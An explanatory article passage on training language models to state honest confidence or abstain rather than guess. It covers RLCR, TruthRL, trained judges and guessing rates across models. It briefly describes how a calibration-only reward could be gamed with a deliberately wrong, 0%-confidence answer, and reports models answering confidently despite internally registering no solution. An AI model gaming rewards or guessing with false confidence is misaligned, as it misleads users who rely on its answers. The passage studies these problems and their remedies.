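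Prompting was much less effective in Qwen3-14B. Terven and colleagues gave it thresholds of 65% and 85% in the prompt. It still answered 79.4% of a set of trivia questions, and 42.9% of those answers were wrong. A model like this needs to learn either to judge its answers better or to act on its judgments.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can train a model to state its confidence and leave the threshold to the user. The usual measure of success is again ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. Confidence is 15 points too high in the first group and correct in the second, so

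ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still make many errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and assigns 0% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence q, between 0 and 1, with each answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

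R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² otherwise. The expected reward is therefore

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.27 for stating 90% and 0.20 for stating 100%. With honest confidence the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

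Both parts of the reward are necessary, because a model rewarded for calibration alone can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. RLCR gives that answer a reward of zero, which is less than an honest attempt with any chance of success earns on average.

The form of the penalty also matters. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected reward of

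0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07

The deliberately wrong answer would then be the better choice.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed both necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so that the model would often lack information. For comparison, they trained a second copy that was rewarded only for right answers, and a separate classifier to predict when that copy would be right. They tested all three on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

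| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

(AUROC here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.)

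The copy of the model rewarded only for right answers seems to have stated near certainty for almost every answer. A model that always states 100% confidence and gets 63% of its answers right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. RLCR almost eliminated this error on HotpotQA with very little loss of accuracy.

The base model's stated confidence was also poor, with an ECE of 0.53, even though base models' internal probabilities tend to be fairly well calibrated. Undoing later training would therefore not have given users a reliable confidence estimate. The base model may have done poorly partly because it followed instructions badly. Still, the result supports the view that poor stated confidence is largely due to a missing ability.

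Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the short analysis that RLCR models write of what might be wrong with their answer. When Damani and colleagues asked the copy trained only for right answers to write the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was still just 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

Calibration transferred only partly to other subjects. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 means that the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. On unfamiliar tests, the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, and these confidences added up to more than 100%.

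A similar experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues also prepared the model with 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis. This improved calibration on other subjects, but accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

### Rewarding abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide whether to answer. A right answer gets a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

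For each question, the model generates a group of responses, and training favors those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains three wrong answers, which earn −1 each, and one "I don't know", which earns 0. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If the other three answers are right and earn 1 each, the average is 0.75 and the same abstention becomes less likely. Whether training encourages abstention therefore depends on how well the model does on each question, whereas a fixed list of good replies cannot adapt in this way. If abstentions and wrong answers both earned −1, training on a group with no right answers would not favor either.

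The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without access to documents. For R-Tuning, an earlier method, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question. If all were wrong, they made "I don't know" the target answer. They then used supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Right, Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | Abstained, Llama 3.1 8B | Right, Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong, Qwen2.5 7B | Abstained, Qwen2.5 7B |
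|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and its right answers by only about one per hundred questions. R-Tuning made Llama abstain about as often, but it removed many more right answers and left more wrong ones. Qwen lost more right answers than Llama under both methods. When the models could also read retrieved documents, training could both reduce wrong answers and increase right ones. On CRAG, one of the four collections, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% while its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

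The trained models still guessed too often on difficult questions. On MuSiQue, the hardest collection, Llama without documents answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly. About a third of its answers were right, below the 50% threshold, so it would have scored better by abstaining every time.

### Training a separate judge

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers to show. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning in Qwen3-14B.

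They first set up a filter that needs few resources: they asked the original model whether its proposed answer was true, then adjusted the resulting probability using 500 questions with known answers. For the second method, a trained judge, they generated four answers to each of 2,000 questions, labeled all 8,000 answers as right or wrong, and trained a copy of the model to predict the labels. Both methods show an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

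At the 65% and 85% thresholds, the filter showed answers to 20.2% of new trivia questions on average, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The trained judge showed answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Using the 8,000 labels to readjust the filter's original score brought no improvement. The readjustment only rescaled the same signal, whereas the judge had learned a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

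The reinforcement learning results were less clear. Terven and colleagues trained four versions, three times each, on 504 questions. The average scores ranged from −0.027 to 0.009, on a scale where always abstaining earns zero. The original model with the threshold in its prompt scored far lower, at −0.141, while the judge scored higher, at 0.042. Scores varied too much from run to run to show which of the four designs was best.

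A model has to abstain occasionally before reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so. If every sampled response to a question is an answer, changing the threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount. Training compares responses with one another, so the change has no effect. The Llama and Qwen models in *TruthRL* already abstained on about 15% of questions, which may have made them easier to train.

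The judge did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a different collection of questions, where it scored −0.012. That was better than the filter's −0.031 but worse than always abstaining. Faulty grading explains part of this, because the automatic grader accepted only exact matches with a listed answer. A person reviewed 150 responses from both collections and found that 40 the grader had marked wrong were correct. With those corrections, the judge's score on NQ-Open was −0.004, too close to zero to show whether it helped or hurt.

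### Training that makes abstention worse

New learning can also teach a model to guess. In the *TruthRL* experiments, fine-tuning on right answers raised Llama's share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 75.2% and eliminated abstention. The model probably didn't know the answers to some of the training questions. Training on them could easily have taught it to give every question a definite answer, even though it could not have learned every fact it was missing.

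OpenAI cites an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. A developer who teaches a model more birthdays to stop it from inventing them may therefore make the problem worse.

Wei and colleagues also found that this training removed a useful ability from Llama. Before the training, when they sampled many responses to a question and took the most common one, the model made fewer errors and abstained more often as the number of samples grew. After fine-tuning on right answers, or reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers, it almost never abstained however many samples they took, so in this respect the training had taught it to guess.

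Training in step-by-step reasoning often has a similar effect. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it usually covers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often fail to abstain even though they register internally that a problem has no solution.

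The cause may be the reward rather than reasoning itself, since developers commonly reward reasoning only for reaching the right answer. RLCR also trains a model to reason, but it improved calibration on unfamiliar subjects, while the accuracy reward made calibration worse. However, Damani and colleagues tested stated confidence on questions that have answers, so a model could do well on their tests and still try to solve a problem that lacks a crucial number. Developers who want a model to recognize such problems probably need to include them in training.

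### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis reports how often a model guesses when it doesn't give the right answer:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

By this measure, OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA figures put o4-mini at 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini at 33%. The scores Kalai and colleagues published for models given no stated rule imply rates of roughly 97% for Gemini 3 Pro, 92% for Grok 4, 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5.

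Artificial Analysis found an even wider range in newer models on its own test, AA-Omniscience. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported guessing rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A capable model evidently does not have to guess most of the time when it lacks an answer. The difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon also suggests that a developer can change this behavior a great deal between generations, although the two rates come from different tests. The cause of the difference is unclear. Google may have used abstention rewards, different training examples or some other method, and the models also ran at different effort settings.

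A model that abstains on every question has a guessing rate of zero, so a low rate is not always a sign of good judgment. In the *TruthRL* results, Qwen had a guessing rate of 13% after R-Tuning and 16% after TruthRL, but it gave nearly twice as many right answers after TruthRL. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. If two models both guess half the time when they lack the answer, the one that knows more will give fewer wrong answers.

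Testers could check whether a model abstains on the right questions by asking it the same questions under several stated penalties for wrong answers, then requiring a best guess wherever it abstained. A model that abstains well would do so more often as the penalty rose, and most of its withheld guesses would be wrong. If a model abstained equally often at every penalty, it would have learned only a fixed level of caution.
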